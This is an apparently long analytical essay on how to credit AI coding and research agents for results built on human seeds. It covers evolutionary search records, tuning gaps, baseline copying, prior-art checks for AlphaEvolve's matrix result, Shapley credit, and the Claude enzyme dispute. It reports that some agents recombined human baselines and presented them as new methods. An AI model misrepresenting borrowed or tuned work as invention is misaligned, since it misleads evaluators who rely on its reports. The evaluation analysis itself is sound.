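Zhang and colleagues propose that a claim about a model requires the model to make every decision the benchmark is meant to test. If the scaffold makes some of those decisions, the evaluator can either hand them to the model or report the score as that of the model and scaffold together. For an agent that improves programs, the evaluator has to decide whether the claim covers only the edits or also the choice of which program to edit next and when to abandon an approach. AlphaEvolve's scaffold chooses which program to edit, whereas autoresearch lets the model choose which experiment to run.

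Even a claim about a whole system should not credit the system with everything in its scaffold. Huang and colleagues added a list of common mistakes with SME2, a recent set of Arm matrix instructions, to the prompt of an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent's average score on 20 kernels rose from 0.083 to 0.167, although five got slower. Somebody who offers that agent as a tool for writing SME2 kernels can reasonably count the list as part of it, but the list has to count as help if the claim is that the agent can work out how to use unfamiliar hardware.

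## Reading the search record for new ideas, tuning and copying

Experiments that swap the seed, the search method or the scaffold compare final scores. But an agent can reach the same score by inventing an algorithm, tuning the constants in an old one or copying a method it learned in training. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to read the search record, which contains every program the agent wrote, along with the program it was derived from, its score and the prompt that produced it.

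*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 of these records. The runs came from four open-source frameworks for evolutionary code search: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. They used five language models on 16 tasks, six of which were mathematical problems in Python and ten were programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench in C++. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 unique programs. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to a recorded point in a run and repeat the step with or without changes.

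Most of these programs were dead ends. The median winner was six edits away from its seed on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. A person can therefore read every edit that led to the winner and check whether each edit's idea was already in the seed or the prompt.

### What the edits did

The researchers read samples of edits until no new types appeared, and found nine in total. A language model then labeled every edit in the dataset. The examples in the table are real edits.

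| Type of edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | A slightly different cooling rate in a search |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine | A bonus for positions at the boundary |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm | A formula replaces a search through many graph sizes |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | A search gains another kind of random move |
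| Efficiency | The cost, but not the output | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A mistake | The program checks whether a calculation failed |
| Pruning | The program loses a part | The last phase of a search disappears |
| Refactor | The layout, but not the behavior | A definition moves above the code that uses it |
| External dependency | The libraries the program uses | The program starts using JAX, a numerical library |

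Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 3.58 times as high for external dependencies. If 25% of other edits improved the score, the success rates for these three types would be about 34%, 35% and 54%.

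The figure for external dependencies is the least reliable. It comes from only 104 edits, and Pelleriti and colleagues report that the labeling model failed their check only on this type. In that check, one of the researchers labeled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the researcher and the model chose exactly the same labels for 74.5% of them.

The odds ratios also count any improvement on the parent program, including repairs to a broken one. The refactor in the table raised the score by 9,248, although a refactor doesn't change a program's behavior. The parent had probably failed to compile because it used something before defining it. The partial sort raised its program's score by about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, close to the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold, so the parent's score was almost certainly an error code. The edit that introduced JAX replaced a placeholder comment where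 the user was supposed to paste a program. An evaluator should therefore compare each edited program with the best earlier program as well as with its parent.

Tuning looks more useful by that standard. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for the run as among all edits. The ratio was 1.49 for efficiency edits and 1.34 for external dependencies. The paper doesn't list architectural change among the overrepresented types. About two thirds of edits had more than one label, and tuning often accompanied another change, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which part of an edit produced the gain.

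On the contest problems, a rising score in the record did not always mean a better program. When the researchers rescored 30 runs on the contests' private tests, nine had improved on the seed, nine had made it worse and 12 had made no difference. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests.

### Restored lines and repeated prompts

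A long list of edits can make a search look more inventive than it was. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the agent added were ones it had deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. In one run, the agent changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and restored the original line within five iterations. It later deleted and restored the line again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

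The paper's main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but its appendix explains that the rate also includes lines that returned with different numbers or with changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact restorations is therefore lower than 30%. Restoring a line isn't always wasteful, since programmers do the same when they undo a failed experiment. Still, the number of added lines can't be used as a measure of new ideas, because many of those lines bring back deleted code.

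How the agent writes its edits also affects the search record. On one contest problem, 20% of the code lines that DeepSeek's reasoning model changed were deleted lines with new numbers. When the model had to rewrite the whole program instead of editing parts of it, the share fell to 2%. An evaluator comparing two agents' records should check that both used the same format.

EvoReplay can also test whether a breakthrough was a lucky draw. The researchers chose 36 events from the records, sent the saved prompt for each to a language model ten more times, and scored the new programs. The new programs almost always ran, but almost none matched the original program's text. Their median score was 0.76 of the original's.

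Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that a prompt's gain is broadly reproducible even though the exact program is not. The 0.76 is too weak to support this, because it is a fraction of the score and not of the gain. Suppose a parent program packs circles with a total radius of 2.5 and its child reaches 2.6. A replay that scores 0.76 of the child's result reaches only 1.98, which is much worse than the parent. In one of the paper's own examples, the replays scored 0.96 of the original, but the researchers classify them as a return to the parent. To show that a gain is reproducible, an evaluator needs to report

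(replay's score − parent's score) / (original child's score − parent's score)

A median near 1 would mean that the prompt, which includes the parent program and earlier results, reliably leads to the improvement. A median near 0 with an occasional high value would mean that the original gain depended on luck.

### The tuning gap

A program consists of a structure and the constants in it, such as step sizes, tolerances and the number of restarts. Pelleriti and colleagues use this distinction to define the tuning gap of a run:

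tuning gap = run's best score − best score from tuning the constants of one fixed program

A large positive gap means the run found something that tuning this program could not have found. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

They estimated the second term in three steps:

1. A language model read the program and picked up to eight constants worth tuning, with a range for each. It had to leave out constants that define the problem, such as the number of circles to pack.
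2. EvoReplay moved these constants into a list at the top of the program, so that an optimizer could change them without touching anything else.
3. A Bayesian optimizer had 24 attempts. It chose the first eight sets of values at random. For the other 16, it used a statistical model of the results so far to pick promising values.

The researchers applied this tuning to 36 programs from the middle of runs. It raised the scores of 22, made no difference to eight and lowered the scores of six. For 15 of the programs, they compared the tuned score with the final best score of the run the program came from, and the tuned score matched or beat it in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, a run's best score on a triangle-placement problem was 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886, a tuning gap of −0.365.

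These results are strong evidence against crediting the later part of such a run with new ideas. If 24 attempts with a standard optimizer can replace the remaining iterations, those iterations did nothing that required a language model to write code. The true gaps may be smaller than those measured, because 24 attempts are few for tuning a median of six constants. In the six cases where the score fell, the optimizer did not find values as good as the ones already in the program. Including the original values as the first attempt would prevent this.

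But the optimizer worked on programs the agent had already changed, so the result doesn't reduce the agent's credit for the structure it had built by then. The invented run in the table shows why this matters.

| Program | Score as written | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human seed | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Agent's program at iteration 50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Agent's best program at iteration 100 | 0.60 | not tested |

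The tuning gap is −0.01 when measured from iteration 50, so tuning alone could have matched the second half of the run. The gap is 0.24 when measured from the human seed. Tuning the seed would have gained only 0.06, and the agent's structural changes in the first half account for most of the remaining gain. A reader who saw only the first gap might wrongly conclude that the agent had merely tuned a human program.

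Pelleriti and colleagues make this mistake easy by calling the fixed program the "seed structure", although they tuned programs from the middle of runs. They don't report the same test on the human seeds. Ferreira and colleagues did tune a human seed, Karpathy's script, with classical optimizers and found almost no gap. An evaluator should tune the seed and at least one intermediate program, with the same number of attempts for each.

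The gap also depends on how many constants a program exposes. If one framework tends to hard-code values that another calculates, the optimizer can adjust more in the first framework's programs. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a program's original score next to its tuned score.

### Copying from the human baselines

An architectural change can still be someone else's idea. This is a particular problem on MLS-Bench, which gives agents the full code of several human methods and asks them to invent a better one. Experts who reviewed the submissions for Lyu and colleagues found that most of the submissions recombined parts of those methods and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help. The experts described the work of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.6 Plus as mostly hyperparameter search presented as method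 discovery.

Lyu and colleagues also devised a statistical test for copying, which Liu and colleagues later applied to their JANUS agent. It has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the submission's code is to each human baseline. The similarity s is the number of short code sequences that two programs share, divided by the number of different sequences in either.
2. Average the baselines' performance β, giving more weight to the baselines that the submission resembles: q = (s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …). Dividing q and the submission's score by the best baseline's score puts different tasks on one scale.
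3. Plot the submissions' scores against q. If an agent scores well mainly when its code resembles strong baselines, the fitted line slopes upward.

In the original study, the line sloped upward for all five models together and for each one separately. The slope was statistically significant for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.6 Plus, the three models with the lowest scores. In the JANUS study, JANUS had a flatter line than the other agents and scored comparatively well even when q was low. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that its gains go beyond imitation. But they report the result only as a plot, without the slopes or any measure of uncertainty, so the difference between the agents may be due to chance.

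The test has a more basic weakness, because q does not measure how much an agent copied. Suppose the best baseline scores 1 and a weaker one scores 0.5. A submission with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to them has a q of 0.875. A submission with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 has the same q, although it shares almost nothing with either baseline. An upward slope can also appear without any copying. When all the baselines for a task are strong, q is high whatever the agent writes, and agents may also do well on those tasks. An evaluator should report the highest single similarity alongside q and compare submissions within the same task.

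Text similarity misses copying when an agent renames variables, reorders steps or rewrites a method in another style. It also misses ideas taken from papers or code outside the set of baselines. It can overstate copying too, because two programs can share most of their text to load the same data while a single different line contains an important new idea. In EvoReplay's replays, programs with different text sometimes had nearly the same score, which illustrates how loosely text and performance are related.

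A more direct test is to rerun the agent with the same task description and budget but without access to the baselines' code. A large drop in the score would show that the agent relied on the code, though not that it copied an idea. For the few programs that matter most, a specialist can write out each method in plain steps and compare them.

### The 48-multiplication result

Hiding the baselines cannot remove what a model learned in training. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result shows how hard it can be to tell whether a result is new.

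The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of their entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so any reduction repeats at each level. For matrices with about a million rows, a method with 48 multiplications would need 19% fewer in total than one with 49. The reduction repeats only if the method never assumes that a × b equals b × a, because that is not true of blocks. A method that works in one number system may also fail in another.

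In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. They called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The claim is limited to this setting because AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had already reached 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

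A closer precedent is Kaporin (2024), *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, which reported a method with 48 multiplications over the complex numbers before AlphaEvolve did. The Brent equations are the conditions that the coefficients of any such method must satisfy. Kaporin reduced the number of unknowns and then solved the equations numerically, without a language model. The paper's reference list includes a companion paper that checks the method to within the rounding error of computer arithmetic.

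Davis, who did not mention Kaporin, raised a different objection in June 2025. If AlphaEvolve's method needs complex multiplications even for real matrices, and each takes three real multiplications, then the method actually takes between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices. He doubted that the result had much practical value.

Later the same month, the mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the need for complex numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025). They used the fact that a matrix multiplication method stays valid after a change of coordinates. To multiply A by B, one can instead multiply U⁻¹AV by V⁻¹BW. The V's cancel, which leaves U⁻¹(AB)W, and removing U and W gives AB. Each choice of U, V and W turns one method into another with the same number of multiplications. They searched this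 family for a version with rational coefficients.

The symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method generate all 48 of its products from just two. This narrowed the search to coordinates in which those two products and four basic symmetries contained only rational numbers. The resulting method works in any number system that allows division by 2, which answers Davis's objection.

| Date | Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
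|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | Any number system |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2024 | Kaporin | 48 | Complex numbers |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| June 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Any number system with division by 2 |

AlphaEvolve's method may still be new even though its multiplication count was not. The two methods are different if no change of coordinates turns Kaporin's into AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve also reduced the number of multiplications for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63, and Dumas and colleagues found a rational version of that method as well.

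People have since done much of the work of making the 48-multiplication method practical. The first rational version needed 315 additions and other simple operations besides its 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced this to 204. Judging by the largest term in the formula for total operations, the first version would beat a well-optimized form of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁸ rows. The newer version needs about 24 million rows, and further changes of coordinates lower the threshold again. The threshold is still far beyond most uses, so Davis's doubts about practical value remain. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a variant with smaller numerical errors.

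Nothing published settles whether the language model remembered Kaporin's result. Remembering the abstract would not have supplied the answer, because AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the coefficients numerically. But the model could have known from the abstract that 48 was possible, which can help a search.

### How to search for prior art

Kaporin's paper was easy to miss. It appeared in a Russian journal, and its title mentions neither matrices nor multiplication. The 2025 paper on the rational method notes the earlier announcement of a similar result only in a footnote, and the history at the start of the 2026 paper goes straight from AlphaTensor's 47 to AlphaEvolve's 48. An evaluator who relied on the papers that cite AlphaEvolve could easily overlook it. A more thorough search has six steps:

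1. **State the result exactly.** For a matrix method, this means the matrix sizes, the number of multiplications, the number system, whether the method assumes a × b = b × a, and whether it is exact or approximate. For a kernel, it means the operation, precision, input sizes and chip.
2. **Search for the object under several names.** Specialists write the 48-multiplication result as (4,4,4;48) or ⟨4×4×4:48⟩, and a search for either may find papers that a search for "faster matrix multiplication" would miss. The search should include record tables, code repositories, theses and journals in other languages.
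3. **Ask a specialist before announcing the result.** The evaluator should give the specialist the full method, because a precedent may use different terms for the same steps.
4. **Test whether the precedent is the same method.** Some properties survive a change of coordinates. In AlphaEvolve's 48 products, for example, 32 combine only matrices of rank 1 and 16 combine only matrices of rank 2. A method with a different split cannot be the same one in other coordinates, although a matching split does not prove that two methods are the same. For ordinary programs, a person has to compare the steps, because the code may look completely different.
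5. **Compare dates.** The evaluator needs the date when the precedent first became public, including any preprint, talk or code release, and the training cutoff of every model in the system. If the precedent appeared after the last cutoff and the agent had no internet access, the model could not have learned it in training. If it appeared earlier, the model may have seen it.
6. **Test the model's memory.** Without the seed, hints or feedback, the evaluator asks the same model several times for the best method it knows, then repeats the test with the problem in disguise. If the model produces the method at once, recall is the likely explanation. If it does not, recall is still possible, because a model may use knowledge during a long search that it does not produce when asked.

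The cutoff in step 5 has to cover all of a model's training. Developers sometimes add newer material after the main phase, so the published date may be too early. Kaporin's paper came out in 2024 and AlphaEvolve's result in May 2025, so close together that an evaluator would need the exact month of each cutoff. People can also supply knowledge the model lacks, so the evaluator should search the prompt and any experience library for the precedent.

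Benchmark designers can prevent some of these problems. Lyu and colleagues turned off web search in their main experiments and included the strongest known method they could reproduce among each task's baselines. An agent that only retrieves a published method is then unlikely to beat the best baseline. It could still win with a stronger method that the designers missed or failed to reproduce, so a submission that wins by a wide margin needs its own prior-art search.

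## Dividing the credit and wording the claim

Once an evaluator knows which ideas came from the agent, they may want to express the agent's share as a single number. Researchers tried this long before language models could write code.

### Two early attempts

John Koza did much to develop genetic programming, which improves programs through random changes and recombination. In their 2003 book *Genetic Programming IV*, Koza and colleagues define an "AI ratio" as what the automated method delivers divided by the intelligence a person supplies to apply it to a particular problem. In genetic programming, that person supplies the inputs a program can read, the operations it can use, a measure of success, the settings for the run and a rule for when to stop. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it would have a low ratio because engineers and chess experts put years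 of work into making it good at this one game.

Nobody can calculate this ratio, because neither of its quantities has a unit. It can also mislead, since a program that solves a trivial problem with almost no help would have a very high ratio.

In a 1983 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Douglas Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for a tournament win and his program Eurisko about 40%. Eurisko modified its own rules of thumb, and in 1981 Lenat used it to design the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. During the preparation, he regularly went through Eurisko's results, removing rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. The percentages were his personal judgment, and he added that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

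### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a general rule for dividing what a group achieves. The contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in score when it joins. Because that change can depend on who joined earlier, the rule averages it over every possible order. For contributor i in a group of n,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

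where v is the score a set of contributors achieves, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With only an agent and a seed, there are two orders, and the formula becomes

agent's value = ½ × [ (agent alone − neither) + (both − seed alone) ]

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values add up to the group's total gain. Contributors with identical effects get equal credit. A contributor that never changes the score gets nothing. If two scores are added together, each contributor's value for the combined score is the sum of its values for the two scores.

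If neither Lenat nor Eurisko could have won alone, each adds nothing by joining first and the whole win by joining second. The Shapley value averages these two cases and gives them 50% each. With two contributors, the difference between their shares equals the difference between what they achieve alone, so a 60/40 split in Lenat's favor would require his solo result to exceed Eurisko's by a fifth of a win.

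In the radio-slicing experiment, an agent wrote programs to divide a base station's capacity. The experiment provides all the scores the two-contributor formula needs. The table uses the held-out normalized gains Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari report for two of their seeds.

| | Expert rule as seed | Fixed-threshold rule as seed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Seed alone | 58.9 | 0 |
| Agent alone | 32.1 | 32.1 |
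| Both | 64.9 | 51.0 |
| Agent's Shapley value | 19.05 | 41.55 |
| Seed's Shapley value | 45.85 | 9.45 |
| Agent's share | 29% | 81% |

With the expert rule, the agent adds 32.1 points if it comes first and 64.9 − 58.9 = 6.0 if it comes second, an average of 19.05. With the fixed-threshold rule, it adds 32.1 points if it comes first and 51.0 if it comes second, an average of 41.55. Variation between runs gives standard errors of about 3 and 4 points, so the decimals mean little.

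The same agent, with the same budget, gets more than twice as many points in one case as in the other. The expert rule and the agent partly do the same job, so their separate scores add up to 91.0, 26.1 more than they reached together. The Shapley value subtracts half of that overlap from each one's score. The fixed-threshold rule was worthless by itself but raised the agent's score by 18.9, and the Shapley value credits half of that gain to each. So an agent's Shapley value describes its part in one particular partnership and can't be used to measure its ability.

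### Which number answers which question

For the expert rule, the same four scores give several different answers.

| Question | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent add for somebody who already has the expert rule? | 64.9 − 58.9 | 6.0 |
| How far does the agent get without the rule? | 32.1 − 0 | 32.1 |
| How much worse would the result be without the rule? | 64.9 − 32.1 | 32.8 |
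| How should the two share a reward for the joint result? | Average over both orders | 19.05 for the agent |

A network operator deciding whether to pay for the search needs the 6.0. A forecaster who wants to know how much AI can do without expert code needs the 32.1, although people also supplied the prompt and the simulator behind it. The Shapley value, 19.05, is useful for dividing something, such as a prize or a royalty, between parties with equal claims, which few readers of AI research are doing. An evaluator should therefore publish all four scores and treat the Shapley value as optional.

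### A calculation with five components

The number of combinations grows quickly with more contributors, and most studies remove only one component at a time. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 2⁵ = 32 versions of an agent with five common scaffold components, each on or off. The table gives the exact Shapley values for the small model Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Both benchmarks are scored from 0 to 1.

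| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection on each step | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use accounts for most of the gain on both benchmarks. Planning has a negative value, meaning that adding it lowered the score on average. On HotpotQA, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so the evidence for harm is modest.

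"Exact" here means only that the calculation covers every combination. The scores are noisy because each version answered only 100 questions. The version with tools alone scored 0.284 on HotpotQA in the main run but averaged 0.233 when Liu repeated the test with ten random seeds.

The values also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's HotpotQA score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's from 0.369 to 0.441. The larger model was run only once, so this reversal is tentative.

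The bare agent's score on GSM8K may be misleadingly low. Shapley values add up to the full agent's score minus the bare agent's score. The five GSM8K values add up to 0.240, and the full agent scored 0.24, so the model without any components must have scored about zero. Yet Meta reported about 84% for the same model on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt. The bare setup may have prevented the model from giving answers that the scorer could accept, in which case the analysis credits tool use with solving a problem that the experiment created.

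### Objections to any single split

The most basic objection is that a joint result may have no correct division. When neither contributor can achieve anything alone, as Lenat said of himself and Eurisko, each could claim 100% of the credit. Shapley's rule gives them half each because it treats them symmetrically, but an engineer who spent two years on a program might reasonably object to an equal split with an agent that spent an afternoon. The best reply is to report the interaction separately, as in "The seed alone reached 58.9, the agent alone 32.1 and both together 64.9", which involves no disputed judgment about fairness.

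The zero point is also a choice. In the radio experiment, zero is the score of a rule that people wrote. A program that gave all the capacity to ordinary traffic would break all four promises at every step. The four slices have weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each broken promise subtracts half its slice's weight, so the program would lose 1.7 per step and gain at most 0.6 for ordinary traffic. That puts it at about −100 on the normalized scale. If "neither" means this program, the agent's share rises from 29% to 42% with the expert rule and falls from 81% to about 60% with the fixed-threshold rule. The lower the zero point, the closer both shares come to 50%. An evaluator can't avoid this choice but can make it visible by naming the program that scores zero and repeating the calculation with a second one.

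The agent's share depends just as much on how the evaluator lists the contributors. Suppose an agent achieves nothing unless it has all ten human inputs in the earlier inventory. The agent gets half the credit if the evaluator counts the humans as one contributor, but only one eleventh if each input counts separately. As a remedy, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 to divide the credit between groups first and then within each group. If all the human inputs are in one group, the agent again gets half, however finely the evaluator divides that group. But someone still has to choose the groups, and it is not obvious, for example, whether a scaffold belongs with the humans who wrote it or with the agent that runs in it.

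Finally, some combinations are impossible to run, and others would take too much computation. An evolutionary search cannot select good programs without an evaluator, and nobody can remove what a language model learned from human code and still have a working model. Researchers can often replace an input with a cruder version, such as a minimal prompt or a pass-or-fail score, but the result then measures the improvement over that version. Ten human inputs and an agent make 2,048 combinations, half of which include the agent. Testing that half with ten runs of 64 proposals each, as in the radio experiment, would require about 655,000 programs. Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders makes the computation manageable, but it doesn't help with combinations that cannot exist.

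### Scales of autonomy

A label can be more honest than a percentage when the evidence is thin. Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent for research mathematics, and the paper that introduced it in February 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, proposes rating AI-assisted results on two scales. One describes who did the work:

- **H, primarily human.** People did most of the mathematics, and AI played a minor part.
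- **C, collaboration.** Both people and AI made substantial contributions.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** The AI produced the mathematics without essential human help.

The other rates the result from 0 to 4: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough. A0 is a result that an AI found by itself but that hardly matters, while H4 would be a landmark in which AI had a small role. Using separate scales prevents an impressive theorem from making the AI's role look larger, or full autonomy from making a minor theorem look important. Feng and colleagues also propose publishing the important prompts and replies with each result, so that others can check the rating.

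The letters don't show the number of attempts. The same paper describes a test of Aletheia on 700 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which led to autonomous solutions to four of them. Each solution can deserve an A, but to judge how reliable the system was, a reader also needs to know that it was tested on 700 questions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, covers agents in general and defines its five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the agent throughout, while an observer can only watch and stop it.

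Neither scale is enough to rate an agent that starts from a seed, because people can do most of the work before the run begins. Nobody had to intervene in the radio-slicing searches, so they would all count as autonomous if rated on the run alone. Yet the agent added 6.0 points to one seed and 51.0 to another. An autonomy label for a seeded search should therefore come with the seed's score.

### What counted as a discovery in the enzyme dispute

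A dispute in September 2026 showed how much the word "discovery" can matter. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and is found in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

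According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), humans gave Claude Mythos 5 agents a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and a research brief asking for undiscovered reverse transcriptase systems. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions that used 215.6 million tokens. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

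Anthropic treats noticing the pattern as the discovery. Its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues that ordinary software for searching genetic databases looks only for features specified in advance. Anything else goes unnoticed until an expert looks at the sequences, and there are far too many for experts to examine. An agent that spots anomalies without being told to look for them would remove that bottleneck. The abstract makes a more cautious claim than the title, concluding that language models can "initiate biological discoveries".

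The biologist Lucas Harrington set a higher standard. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Anthropic had not worked that out. Its scientists showed in the lab that cells make a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats, but as Constantin notes, they had not shown that the enzyme is active. The MIT Technology Review article took a middle position, that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying is legitimate scientific work and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

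Other critics questioned whether Claude was first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts".

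No public evidence shows that Claude learned the pattern from Mestre's team. The agent's record shows it looking at the DNA and counting the repeats, which is consistent with an independent observation but does not rule out earlier exposure. A useful test would be to give the same brief to a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first shared its findings.

Anthropic's own descriptions of the human role also differ. Its announcement, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, said the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely". On the Aletheia scale, the 21.5-hour search could get an A, while the project as a whole is closer to a C.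 The announcement applied the word "autonomously" to the discovery, a term readers could easily take to mean the whole project.

### Three headlines rewritten

Most of these disagreements would be smaller if the claim itself stated what people supplied and what the agent did. Anthropic's could read:

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Its agents filed 19 reports in 21.5 hours and 949 Claude Code sessions. One described a row of DNA repeats beside a known enzyme, which Anthropic had not found in any publication. Anthropic's scientists then directed further analysis and did the lab work. The system's function is unknown, and a Copenhagen team says it had already seen the repeats.

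This version replaces "novel" with "not in any publication" because it uses the published literature as its baseline. It is much longer than a headline, but a shorter version that is still accurate is "Claude flags an unpublished DNA repeat pattern in a search set up by Anthropic's scientists".

The radio-slicing paper has a numerical headline. Its abstract reports that an evolved program improved the speed of ordinary traffic by 44.5% over the best fixed allocation on a real test network. That is accurate, but a fixed allocation is an easy baseline. In the test, the signal of one service became so weak that no permitted share of capacity could keep its promise. The fixed allocation went on giving that service 35% of the capacity, while the evolved program cut its share to the minimum. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also trained a controller by reinforcement learning in the same simulator,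 and it did slightly better than the evolved program. With that result included, the claim becomes:

During a long signal fade, a 98-line program that Claude wrote through evolutionary search carried 228.6 megabits per second of ordinary traffic. The best fixed allocation carried 158.2, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning carried 235.6. Each controller had one two-minute run. The seed and the number of programs tried were not reported for this search.

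The prompt needs a mention too, because its wording affected the programs. When it stated the facts about the radio environment confidently, 13 of the model's first 20 programs included a rule for giving up on a service that could not be saved. With more hesitant wording, only 3 of 20 did. No version of the prompt produced a rule with the right threshold, so the search had to find it. The evolved program's real advantage over the reinforcement-learning controller is that people can read and correct it, so a headline about readability would have represented the work better than the 44.5% figure.

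Google's claim that AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of its computing resources needs only a few additions:

AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system built around Google's Gemini models, started from the job-scheduling rule Google already used. Using a simulator that Google's engineers supplied, it found a new rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources compared with the old one. Google has not reported how many programs the search tried.

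The 0.7% stands, but a reader can now see that a whole system improved a rule already in use.

### A reporting checklist

A paper or announcement about an agent that improves human work should state the following, with "not reported" or "not tested" where an answer is missing:

1. **Subject of the claim.** Is it about the final program, the whole search system or the language model?
2. **Seed.** Who wrote it, where can readers find the code, and what does it score unchanged on the held-out cases?
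3. **Other human inputs.** What were the full prompt, formulation, evaluator and tools, and what did people change during or between runs?
4. **Baseline.** Which version and settings did the evaluator use, on what hardware, and what is the strongest known alternative?
5. **Model and scaffold.** Which exact versions ran, and which decisions did the scaffold make for the model?
6. **Budget.** How many programs, runs, tokens, dollars and hours of human work did the result take, including failed attempts?
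7. **Comparisons.** What did the agent score without the seed, and what did a simpler search score with it?
8. **Result.** What are the raw held-out scores, how much do they vary between runs, and which program scores zero on any normalized scale?
9. **Novelty.** Who searched for earlier work, when, and could the model have seen it in training or in users' conversations?
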